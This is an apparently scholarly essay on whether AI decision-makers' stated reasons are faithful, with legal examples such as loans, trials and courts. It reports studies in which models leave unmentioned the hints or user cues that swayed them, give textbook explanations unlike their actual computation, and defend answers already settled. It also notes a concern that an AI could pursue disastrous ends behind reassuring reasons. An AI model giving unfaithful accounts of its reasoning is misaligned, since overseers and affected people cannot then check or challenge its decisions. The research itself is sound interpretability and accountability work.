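The keyword search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. Reasoning that notes the professor's opinion and then argues for the same option on other grounds passes the keyword search but may fail Claude's test. For hints of this kind, the panel method accepted 883 cases that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only 2 that the panel method rejected. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude's judgments.

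Comparing Anthropic's 39% for R1 with either of Young's figures therefore does not show that the model improved. A lawyer should also prefer the stricter standard, because a bank can list an applicant's postcode in a letter among the facts it received without admitting that the postcode counted against her.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove that its stated reasoning is unfaithful. For example, the hint might lead the model to reconsider an option and find good grounds for it, and those grounds might then produce the answer. But the account would still be incomplete, and if the hint were someone's race, a court hearing a discrimination case would care about the omission.

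The test may also make models look more open about their reasons than they are. Hints usually point to a wrong answer, and a model may treat a suspicious hint differently from a useful one. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A postcode that predicts loan default is more like a helpful hint, so a model may be less likely to acknowledge using it.

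### Cues in the file

A bank's model would probably find the postcode in a document, not in a remark from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether this matters. In one of their scenarios, the question was how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also saw signs that the user was liberal or conservative. Gema and colleagues varied two things:

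- the form of the cue: a plain summary of the person's views, or raw material such as emails or browsing history that implied them;
- its place: in the user's message, or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's files.

They then counted how many of the answers that sided with the user came with reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 open-weight models stated such a decision more often for summaries than for raw material, and more often for cues in the user's message than for identical text in a tool result. The gap between messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

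A model that rarely follows cues has little to disclose, so Gema and colleagues also calculated the share of all answers that took the user's side with no admission of this in the reasoning. If half of all answers took that side and 60% of those came with an admission, the share would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, or 20%. The measured share was higher for tool results on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

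Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which the model took a firm position without any cue, but only about half the remaining answers took the user's side, and some of those that didn't mention the cue might have taken that side without it. That affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between the places where the cue appeared, because its text was the same in each. The comparison matters most for official decisions, because an agency's model would get many of its facts from raw documents that it looked up, and these models disclosed the cue least often under those conditions.

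Asking for better reasons had mixed results. Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of every relevant piece of information. This narrowed the gap between how open models were about cues in user messages and cues in tool results for seven models, but widened it for four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mostly because they became less open about cues in the user's message.

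Outsiders have a harder time running these tests on leading commercial models, many of which show only a summary of their reasoning. Anthropic reported that the written reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 was "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This doesn't show whether the stated reasons drove the model's decisions, because a model can do exactly what its reasoning leads a reader to expect and still leave out why it preferred that course.

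### Supplying what was missing

Refusals often cite something the applicant did not provide, such as proof of income. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested such reasons by supplying the missing item and asking the model again.

One question was which of two films had the director who died later. The model received short profiles of six films, chose one, and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile saying the director had died in 2010. The sentence was taken from another film and was untrue, but the reason the model gave was only that the information was missing. When asked afresh, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

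Any edit might change a model's choice, so Rastogi also tried adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile. In two more versions, he added each of the two sentences to an option the model had never mentioned. Asking again without any edits always produced the original choice, so every switch came from an edit.

The main result comes from three small models choosing among four options on about 380 questions. In 25 cases, the missing fact made the model switch to the option it had rejected, but the irrelevant sentence did not. In 7 cases, the irrelevant sentence caused the switch and the missing fact did not. The odds ratio is 25 ÷ 7 = 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The result held when any one of the three models was dropped.

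This is evidence that the stated reason sometimes mattered, but not that it usually did. In well over 300 cases, neither sentence affected the other's result. Among questions that compared dates, supplying a missing date changed the choice only about one time in ten.

The finding also failed to replicate clearly. Three other models produced 10 switches against 6, a ratio of 1.67 that could easily be chance. When the original three models chose among six options, the count was 32 against 15, which was no longer significant after Rastogi corrected for twelve comparisons. Both differences were in the same direction as the first, so the effect may be real but too small for these samples to detect reliably.

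Rastogi's strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence, so it didn't depend on the content of the reason. With six options, there were 36 cases in which the model switched when the sentence was added to the rejected option but not when it was added to the unmentioned one, and only 9 of the reverse. The rejected option was probably the runner-up, so a small change could make the model choose it. The inserted sentences also differed in how naturally they read. In the third of cases where they were most alike, the main ratio fell to 2.00, which could have been due to chance.

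Even a perfect version of this test would miss some faithful reasons, because a refusal with two independent grounds, like the one in the public housing case, would stand if either were removed. Rastogi also found that in about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact, an error anyone with the file could catch.

### Comparing reported and actual weights

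Dillon Plunkett and colleagues asked models to report their attribute weights, much as Morris and colleagues had asked people. For *Self-Interpretability*, they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, preferences that nobody could guess:

1. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat.
2. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, such as ceiling height.
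3. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The training data showed the choices but never the weights.
4. They had the models make new choices for each character and calculated the weights behind them.
5. In separate sessions, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

GPT-4o's reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Without the training in step 3, the same model's reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10, so general knowledge about what people like in a flat can't explain the result. The trained model had learned something about its own new preferences and could report it in numbers.

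Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.74. The training also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 on choices for new characters, where the model had to rely on existing information about what someone like Jean Valjean would want.

*Self-Interpretability* compares these results with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes, and suggests that the trained models were about as accurate. However, the two tests differed in several ways.

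| | People choosing homes | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Their own | Random ones from training, for invented characters |
| Attributes | 9 | 5 |
| Before reporting | Made 100 choices they could remember | Saw none of its choices |
| Correlation | One for each person, then averaged | One for all 500 weights together |
| Training in reporting | None | None for 0.54, correct examples for 0.74 |

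Some of these differences favour the people. They could think back over what they had just chosen, and many had used only one attribute. Others favour the model, most importantly the training on correct answers that led to its 0.74 result.

The random weights also make a high correlation easier to reach. Half of them were negative, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. If the weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that knows only whether each attribute counts for or against a home would reach a correlation of about 0.87. People choosing homes presumably mostly agree that a better kitchen is better, so knowing the direction raises their correlation less.

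Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were introspecting. The models might have learned to describe a preference while learning the preference itself, without later examining how they decide. Nisbett and Wilson's test of whether the chooser knows more than an observer would be most useful for the existing preferences, because another model could probably guess many of the preferences GPT-4o attributes to Jean Valjean. *Self-Interpretability* cites a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues in which models passed a test of this kind after training, each predicting its own answers better than other models could. That result doesn't show whether a model knows why it gives those answers.

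The training result may be the most useful one for a bank. The bank could calculate its model's real weights from thousands of test applications, train the model to report them, and check the reports on applications it had held back. If the bank left postcodes out of the test, though, neither the weights nor the reports would show the effect of postcodes.

### Comparing the account with the computation

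All the tests described so far use a model's answers to infer what drove them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace how it adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total, another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total must end in 5, and together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This is a good justification, since anyone who follows that method will get 95, but the model didn't use it. The model had learned to add and had separately learned how people describe adding. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory of how people explain their choices.

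The tracing has its own limits. It relies on a simplified copy of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model did the sum without writing out any working, and a sum is far simpler than a loan decision.

To test longer reasoning, researchers often use probes, simple programs trained to predict something about a model from its internal activity. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Boppana and colleagues found that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Those later passages can't have produced the answer, even if they defend it soundly.

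In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes of a model's internal activity to predict whether it would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written a word did as well as a language model that read the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than that reader. The internal activity therefore contained information about the hint's influence that the reader couldn't get from the text.

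Probes can't replace stated reasons, however. Researchers have to train a probe on examples of the influence they are looking for, so it won't detect one that nobody suspected. It also shows only that the model's activity correlates with an influence, not how the influence worked.

A less demanding method is to alter the model's reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut it short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. Young reports that the amount of change varied considerably by task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. The stated reasons may therefore be more faithful for a ten-step benefit calculation than for a judgment about whether an applicant seems reliable.

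### Letting a solver decide

Another approach is to stop the language model from making the final decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial:

1. A language model turns the trial's criteria into logical conditions and searches the patient's record for facts that settle each one.
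2. If the record doesn't settle a condition, a written policy supplies a default where there is one. Otherwise the system marks the condition as unresolved.
3. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, decides whether the patient qualifies.
4. The solver finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision.
5. A language model puts the decision, the assumptions and those facts into words.

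Suppose a trial accepts only patients with stage IV cancer and good kidney function, and a patient has stage III cancer and poor kidney function. VERDICT would list both, because changing only one would leave her ineligible. If both changed, the decision would have to change too, since the solver works out the decision and the list from the same conditions.

Its developers tested ordinary language models on the same property. When a model rejected a patient, they edited her record so that the model's stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the model again. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the model. When the decision stayed the same, the model had cited the wrong reasons or left some out.

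Some of the failures were probably due to invalid edits in the test. Another language model had checked that each edit was valid, but a clinician who reviewed a sample accepted only about 80%. Even if no invalid edit changed a decision, the best system's rate on the valid edits would be about 65 ÷ 80 = 81%, and the worst system's about 33%.

VERDICT's guarantee is perfect only for the logical version of the case. It depends on the language model having translated the criteria correctly, found the right facts and applied the policies as written. If someone edits the patient's actual record and reruns the whole system, the model may read the new record differently and the decision may not change. Translation errors seem to be uncommon, affecting 10 of 363 decisions in one test. Missing information was a more common problem, accounting for 31 of the 59 decisions that disagreed with the official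 answers.

The extra structure didn't reduce accuracy. With GPT-4.1, VERDICT had an F1 score of 0.900, compared with 0.884 for the best system that used only a language model. It also handled missing information more consistently. Even when ordinary models received explicit policies already applied to each criterion, they reached the decision the policies required only 71% to 81% of the time. But both tests used synthetic patient records, and real hospital records are much messier.

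A forbidden influence could also enter at the first step. If a language model read an ambiguous employment history less generously because of an applicant's name, the solver would faithfully apply the rules to a biased version of the facts. The Chinese judges who interpreted facts against an unsympathetic landlord did something similar. VERDICT at least records the facts it used and where it found them, so the applicant could dispute them. The method also needs rules precise enough to write as logic. Such rules exist for trial criteria and many benefits, but not for a judge deciding which state has the "most significant relationship" to an accident.

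### Whether everyone gets an equally good explanation

A model might explain the same decision more carefully to some people than to others. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal risk. Each had two versions that differed only in a clue to the person's group, usually a name. The scenario stated the decision, and five language models had to explain it.

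Veldanda found significant differences on all eight of his measures, which included length, tone and reading level. The paired explanations differed by 30 words on average. But he measured the size of each difference and ignored its direction. Almost any change of wording makes two explanations differ by a few words, so he would have found a difference even if no group fared worse overall.

The results are much weaker when they keep the direction of the differences between groups. Only 4 of 25 comparisons were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Women got explanations 17 words longer than men's, with more distinct points. Muslims got explanations with fewer points than Christians did, in slightly more difficult language, but that comparison used only eight scenarios. The differences between racial minorities and white people were small and not significant.

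So the study suggests that some models' explanations are erratic, but it is poor evidence that models consistently give one group worse explanations. Qwen3 32B occasionally generated fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another in the same situation. Its paired explanations differed in length by 74 words on average, compared with 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling Qwen3 to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, did not significantly reduce the difference. An applicant who gets a very short explanation has less to challenge, whether or not her name was the cause.

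To distinguish group bias from inconsistency, researchers could also swap names within the same group. If replacing one white man's name with another's changed the explanation as much as a swap between groups did, the problem would be inconsistency.

### How far an advocate can sway a model

The skill of the person arguing each side can also influence a model that decides legal disputes, and the model's stated reasons might not show this. Suttle and Lillis measured this influence using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in each case, so neither outcome was clearly wrong. Four language models of varying ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups, using the same models or others, acted as judge.

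Because each advocate argued for each side equally often on average, a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would favour each advocate half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measured how far the results departed from an even split:

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. The scale runs from 0 to 0.5, and a result of 0.5 means one advocate always wins.

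Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

Some of this is desirable, because a judge should be open to good arguments. But a better advocate might win by finding a point the other had missed or by presenting the same points more attractively. Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped the weaker ones catch up on content. For many judges, it made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.103 in one condition and 0.107 in the other. If stronger advocates won only because they found better points, the summary would probably have made more difference.

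A low score isn't necessarily good either, because a judge that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will also split its decisions evenly. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had one of the lowest scores when it did almost no reasoning. The study has no human judges for comparison, and good lawyers presumably win more often in front of them too.

The losing side would find none of this in the written ruling. A model could accept the winner's argument, explain it accurately and cite the right law, even though the other side would have won with a better-written brief. A court considering a model could check for this by rerunning the case with new briefs for the same parties. It should also compare each ruling with its stated reasons, because Suttle and Lillis noticed that their judges occasionally argued for one party and then named the other as the winner.

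## Deciding whether machines should have to explain more than people

A court can test a language model by rerunning it with new briefs, which it can't do with a judge. Anyone making rules for both has to decide whether to demand everything that such tests could reveal about the model, or only the kind of reasons a judge gives. Requiring more transparency of machine decision-makers than of human ones is a double standard, but it can be fair if machines differ from people in a way that matters.

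### The case for one standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made the best-known case for treating people and machines alike in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018; printed issue dated 2019). They argued against proposals like one from a House of Lords committee, which wanted to keep AI systems out of decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the systems could fully explain their decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks, which learn from examples how to make decisions.

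1. People affected by a decision need practical reasons, which explain an action by what the decision-maker believed and wanted.
2. Human decision-makers supply nothing more than practical reasons. They don't describe the processes in their brains, and nobody requires them to.
3. Software can supply something equivalent, such as a list of the factors that counted and how heavily.
4. The standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.
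5. Therefore regulators should not demand the inner workings of software that can supply practical reasons as good as a person's.

The first two premises draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain behaviour by physics, by design, or by beliefs and desires. Suppose Mary stays at home on a Saturday night. A scientist could try to describe the state of billions of her neurons, but her friends only want to know that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Zerilli and colleagues think a refused applicant is in the same position as Mary's friends. They support a legal right to explanation and think it could be met by, for example, telling a driver that she would have got the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

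The argument works well against a demand to send that driver a diagram of a neural network. It is weaker against a demand for faithful reasons, because a list of factors can be simple and still be wrong. Premise 2 also understates what the law sometimes requires of people. American credit law requires a loan officer to name the factors he actually considered, and courts in discrimination cases look for an employer's real motive. A single standard in those areas would require faithful reasons from both people and machines, which is stricter than the standard Zerilli and colleagues have in mind.

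### How opaque people are

Zerilli and colleagues also argue that the reasons people give often conceal what influenced the decision. They cite a review that found press coverage prejudices judges and jurors to a similar extent, and a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is swayed by an applicant's grooming. The experiments on shoppers and judges let us assess this claim more exactly.

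| Claim about people | What the experiments support |
|---|---|
| Something can influence people without their reporting it | Well supported, by the stocking and job application studies among others |
| People cannot report how heavily they weigh facts in front of them | Contradicted for homes and films, but only when people had been told to pay attention |
| People invent reasons for choices they really made | Not shown by choice blindness, which concerns choices they did not make |
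| Judges' opinions omit things that influenced their rulings | Supported for sympathy in some cases, but not in the car accident case |
| People are as opaque as machines | Hardly tested on the same task |

The closest thing to a test of the last claim is the war-crimes appeal that researchers gave to both judges and GPT-4o. The model's reasons matched its rulings better than the judges' reasons matched theirs, but that changed with different instructions, and the study used only one appeal. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) points out that Zerilli and colleagues begin by saying people are "frequently mistaken" about their motives and end by denying that human decisions are ever more transparent than a machine's. The experiments support only the first statement.

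People nonetheless feel that they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether that feeling is justified. In each of three experiments, about 400 Americans recruited online read about either a person or an algorithm doing a job, and rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how it was done. The jobs were judging whether a prisoner would reoffend, screening job applicants' video interviews, and diagnosing osteoarthritis from scans. Having to explain something usually shows people how little they know about it, so half the participants had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating, writing "GAP" wherever they got stuck.

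| Decision-maker | Rated at once | Rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm judging prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm screening applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain lowered every rating, but lowered the ratings for people much more than those for algorithms. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. The recruiter kept a lead of 0.80, so participants still felt they knew more about recruiters than about the software.

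Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does the same. To test this, they told some of 400 new participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending, and told the others that people find it very difficult. Those who heard it was easy felt they understood the judge well, but their rating of that understanding fell by 1.38 points after they tried to explain her method. The rating fell by only 0.48 points among those who heard it was difficult. The message made no reliable difference to how far ratings for the algorithm fell. In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist lost most of their false confidence that they understood radiologists.

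These results are good evidence that feeling we understand a judge is a poor reason to demand less explanation from her. They don't show that judges are as opaque as algorithms, because the participants were members of the public who knew nothing about the particular decision-maker. A lawyer who has read two hundred of a judge's opinions may understand her quite well. Bonezzi and colleagues go too far when they write that judges, recruiters and doctors have no duty to say how they decide. Judges often owe the parties reasons, and doctors must explain a treatment before giving it.

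### Whether accuracy is enough

Another argument for opaque systems is that doctors have relied on evidence that a drug helps without knowing how it works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its workings are still uncertain. Meanwhile, convincing theories have led them to harm patients. Surgeons removed as much breast tissue as they could because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at risk of lung cancer, and had to stop the trial early because those taking the supplements were more likely to get cancer and die.

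Some argue that if medicine accepts a drug on the basis of trials, it should accept a diagnostic program on the same terms. Regulators would approve the program for a specific task, test it against ordinary care, and keep checking it afterwards. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, note that some defenders of this view call the preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice". They reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system even to a more accurate one. This matters because patients can't benefit from a program their doctors refuse to use.

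A readable program that finds fewer cancers than an opaque one could still lead to more being found overall if seeing its reasons helps doctors catch what it misses. Suppose the opaque program finds 950 of every 1,000 cancers and the readable one finds 900. If doctors catch 5 of the opaque program's 50 misses and 60 of the readable program's 100, the totals are 955 with the opaque program and 960 with the readable one. These numbers are invented and could easily have gone the other way, so a hospital would have to test doctors and programs working together before deciding whether requiring explanations means finding fewer cancers.

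People can also wrongly assume that a program that is accurate at one task is safe to use for another. In one well-known case, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have endangered asthmatic patients. Defenders of opaque systems say people should use a program only for the task on which researchers tested it. This is sensible, but someone has to notice that the new task is different. Doctors would have an obvious reason to question the prediction if they could see that asthma counted in a patient's favour, but not if they saw only a good accuracy figure.

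The comparison with drugs has another weakness. Nobody fully understands how lithium works, but a psychiatrist can say why she prescribed it to one patient and not another. If she followed an opaque program's recommendation, she could not explain that choice unless she had reached the same conclusion independently.

The argument also assumes that the opaque program is more accurate. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that demanding more transparency from more accurate algorithms might harm society, but the BPS Research Digest commented that this warning depends heavily on the words "yet more accurate", because someone would have to prove it in each area. Zerilli and colleagues, by contrast, accept that a double standard would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators could then try to get the best out of them. It would be strange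 to require more explanation from a program because it is accurate, but a regulator could reasonably require proof of its accuracy that no human decision-maker has to provide.

### Asking for what software can provide

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should have to explain more than people. One is when a design fault causes a disaster. On Lion Air Flight 610, a program in a Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor reported the wrong angle, and all 189 people on board died. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals would be that the program "believed" the nose was too high and acted to correct it. That explanation omits the fact the engineers needed, that the design relied on a single sensor.

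A supporter of one standard could answer that investigators also look beyond a pilot's stated reasons and ask how long he had slept and how the cockpit was laid out. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the workings of the brain sometimes matter too, for example when a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities. But they point out that we can usually find out how a program works, while we often can't find out how a brain does. We can also redesign the program, which makes us more responsible for what it does.

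This leads to what I think is their most persuasive point, though the crash is not its best illustration. Everyone in the debate agrees that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. If transparency is easier to achieve with software, we should expect more of it from software. In 2018, Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet argued that software had greater potential for transparency than people. Rerunning a decision with one fact changed is a clear example of that potential.

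Suppose a bank has a language model decide on the refused applicant, whose postcode may have counted against her. Because such a model can give different answers to the same file, the bank runs the file 100 times with her real postcode and 100 times with one from a wealthier area. The model refuses her 70 times in the first set and 40 times in the second. The difference is 30 percentage points, and its standard error is

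√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.067

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 43 points. The postcode clearly influenced the model, though it didn't settle the matter alone. No amount of questioning would produce a figure like this for a loan officer's decision about her.

The bank must keep the exact version of the model, the file and the settings, or it will be testing a different system. The test also won't show whether the postcode mattered unless the bank thinks to change it. But neither limit justifies excusing the bank from running the test.

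People also have a claim to privacy that programs lack. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention this in a footnote as another possible reason for a double standard but don't develop it. American courts protect officials from questions about how they reached a decision, because such questions could threaten the officials' independence. A bank's scoring model has no independence to protect, though the bank may have trade secrets.

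The other situation in Günther and Kasirzadeh's paper concerns programs whose internal features have no meaning for us. They imagine a neural network that recognises dogs from 1,200 measurements of a picture, and relies on a feature such as

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of one pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. An explanation in ordinary words would therefore be an approximation, and they argue that we could not tell whether it was faithful. Until better methods exist, they say, we have to explain such programs by their design.

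I find this less convincing. Telling an applicant how many layers a network has wouldn't explain why she was refused. Researchers can also test an approximate explanation by checking whether it predicts what happens when the input changes, even if they can't interpret every feature inside the network. If no explanation passes, the natural conclusion is Rudin's, that an organisation should use a readable model for serious decisions when an equally accurate one is available.

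### Whether people live up to their reasons

Peters argues that a stated reason is a commitment about the future as well as a report about the past. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to reject the next inexperienced candidate and will criticise her if she doesn't. People learn to avoid such criticism by acting as they said they would. A reason that was inaccurate when she gave it can therefore become accurate later.

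He supports this with follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the face they had defended by mistake. In a 2018 study, researchers gave people false feedback about how they had rated a political statement, and many then defended the opposite of their original view. Their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

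An explanation program such as LIME does not change how the model it describes makes decisions. Peters imagines a risk model that relies on ethnicity while a separate program explains its predictions by age. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A parole official who wrongly cited age might at least start to base later decisions on age.

Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent, which seems right. But it does less for someone who has already been refused. If a loan officer blames her card debt and then starts refusing people with card debt, his later letters become more faithful, but hers was still misleading. He may also have adopted a bad rule just to be consistent. The evidence comes from studies involving faces and political opinions, where people had no official duties. Peters also takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency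 as a sign that people usually keep to their stated reasons, but applicants who see only their own letters could hardly notice if an officer didn't.

He also assumes that one system decides and another explains. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering is different, because that text can affect its answer. But nothing it writes about one applicant affects its decision on the next unless the bank supplies the model's earlier letters or trains it on them. A bank could do that and then measure whether the model decided consistently. Peters's more general warning still applies, because people may trust a machine's reasons on the false assumption that it will be held to them as a colleague would be.

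Unlike models, people can be punished for misconduct. A judge who lies about her reasons risks disgrace, and a doctor can lose the right to practise. Zerilli and colleagues reply that we punish people to counteract bad motives, which software doesn't have, so penalties only bring people up to the standard machines start from. But a model can learn a bias from its data without any motive, and the company selling it has motives of its own, such as saving money on tests. Since nobody can fine the model, the law has to hold the company and the organisation using the model responsible. They can't check or correct its decisions without information about how it makes them, so holding them responsible is a good reason to require them to collect it.

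### Whether institutions make up for weak minds

Peters also discusses an objection by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who thinks it is a mistake to compare one mind with one machine. Judges work within legal rules, publish opinions and face appeals, and these arrangements may compensate for what a judge fails to notice about herself. The objection belongs to the public reason tradition, which follows John Rawls in holding that anyone who exercises power over citizens owes them reasons that people with different beliefs could accept. On this view, an organisation that automates a decision must still be able to give such reasons.

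Zerilli and colleagues doubt that institutions help so much. Appeals often need the court's permission, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth. Committees make people justify themselves to one another, but a bad justification can still persuade a group. People were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue even when the stranger gave an empty reason, "because I have to make copies".

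Maclure's objection is strong where the fault is visible in the stated reasons, since an appeal court can see that a judge misread a statute, whatever led her to do so. It is weak where the stated reasons are sound but something else decided the case, as the tiny share of successful challenges to jury strikes suggests. Organisations can also apply many of the same checks to software. A person can appeal to a human official against an automated refusal, and a regulator can publish its grounds for approving a diagnostic program. Some philosophers think that good trial results, given as those grounds, meet the demands of public reason without an explanation of each diagnosis.

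### Errors that repeat and errors nobody expects

Zerilli and colleagues deny that machines are distinct from people in how many lives their decisions can affect. A biased model affects everyone who applies for a loan, not just the applicants whose files one biased loan officer handles. But a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a leader who can send an army to war affects more lives than most software does. They argue that a stricter standard should apply to any decision-maker with unusual reach, whether a person or a machine, because the stakes are higher.

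The principle is fair, but it overlooks that one model's errors can fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them. If a hundred officers with different prejudices make the decisions, those 2,000 refusals fall on many sorts of people, and someone who applies again may get a different officer. If one model makes all the decisions, most of the 2,000 people refused may live in the same few postcodes, and they will be refused again next year and at any other bank that buys the same score.

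The same uniformity makes the error easier to find and fix. An auditor needs to test one model instead of a hundred officers, and one correction helps everybody. Scale is therefore a better argument for testing a model before anyone uses it than for giving each applicant a longer letter. Zerilli and colleagues could agree, since they want regular performance reviews as well as certification for serious decisions such as parole.

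Hill argues that AI's opacity can still be cause for concern even if AI is no more opaque than people. Hidden human thinking, he says, is fairly stable, similar from person to person and safe in one respect, since no human official will decide to turn the universe into paper clips. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their developers set. Some theorists fear that such a system could find a disastrous way of following its instructions, and could give reassuring reasons for it just as people do. Hill adds that we know the usual forms of human racism, but an opaque system might invent new ones and hide them better.

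He denies that this is a double standard. If new kinds of human appeared as quickly as new AI systems do, with minds as varied and as indifferent to our concerns, we shouldn't trust them with decisions either. If there were only one kind of AI, and we had watched it behave predictably for a very long time, it might deserve the same treatment as people.

Hill is right that an unfamiliar decision-maker can be more dangerous than a familiar one that is equally opaque. But he makes people sound more predictable than they are. The experiments on judges and on people choosing homes found large differences between cases and between individuals, and the supposedly safe processes in human minds have produced a great deal of discrimination. His argument applies much better to a new language model making open-ended decisions than to a points table that a bank has used for twenty years. It also supports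 testing at least as much as explanation, because a danger nobody has imagined is unlikely to appear in a list of reasons.

### Whether a justification would do better

Some philosophers go further than Górski and argue that if a system can justify its decisions, nobody needs to know how it reached them. People want transparency so that they can get fair treatment, plan, challenge decisions and know whom to trust, and on this view justifications serve all four goals at least as well as explanations of how the system works. Models often rely on stand-ins for what matters, so knowing which ones they used may do little to help us judge whether a decision was right.

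Suppose a hospital program recommends against a knee operation partly because of the patient's postcode. If she learns only that her postcode counted against her, she may suspect prejudice. If the program's justification is instead that the operation rarely succeeds without daily physiotherapy, and that there is no clinic near her home, she can reply that her sister will drive her to one. This justification is more useful to her even if no step in the program resembled it.

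It fails in a different kind of case. Suppose a bank's model refuses black applicants with a credit score below 700 and white applicants with one below 660. A black applicant with a score of 680 gets a letter saying that his score is too low for the risk the bank will take. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so the letter gives a good argument. Supporters of justification admit that it would hide the bias, and rely on regular audits that compare letters across applicants. They add that reading the model might not reveal unfairness either, because race may correlate with repayment in a society with a history of injustice.

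Audits are necessary, but an applicant can't perform one with only the one letter he receives. Discrimination law forbids certain causes of a decision, so he also needs the explanation to know whether he has a case.

### A sentence, a loan and a diagnosis

The arguments pull in different directions depending on whether anybody can check the decision afterwards, and on what a test would cost.

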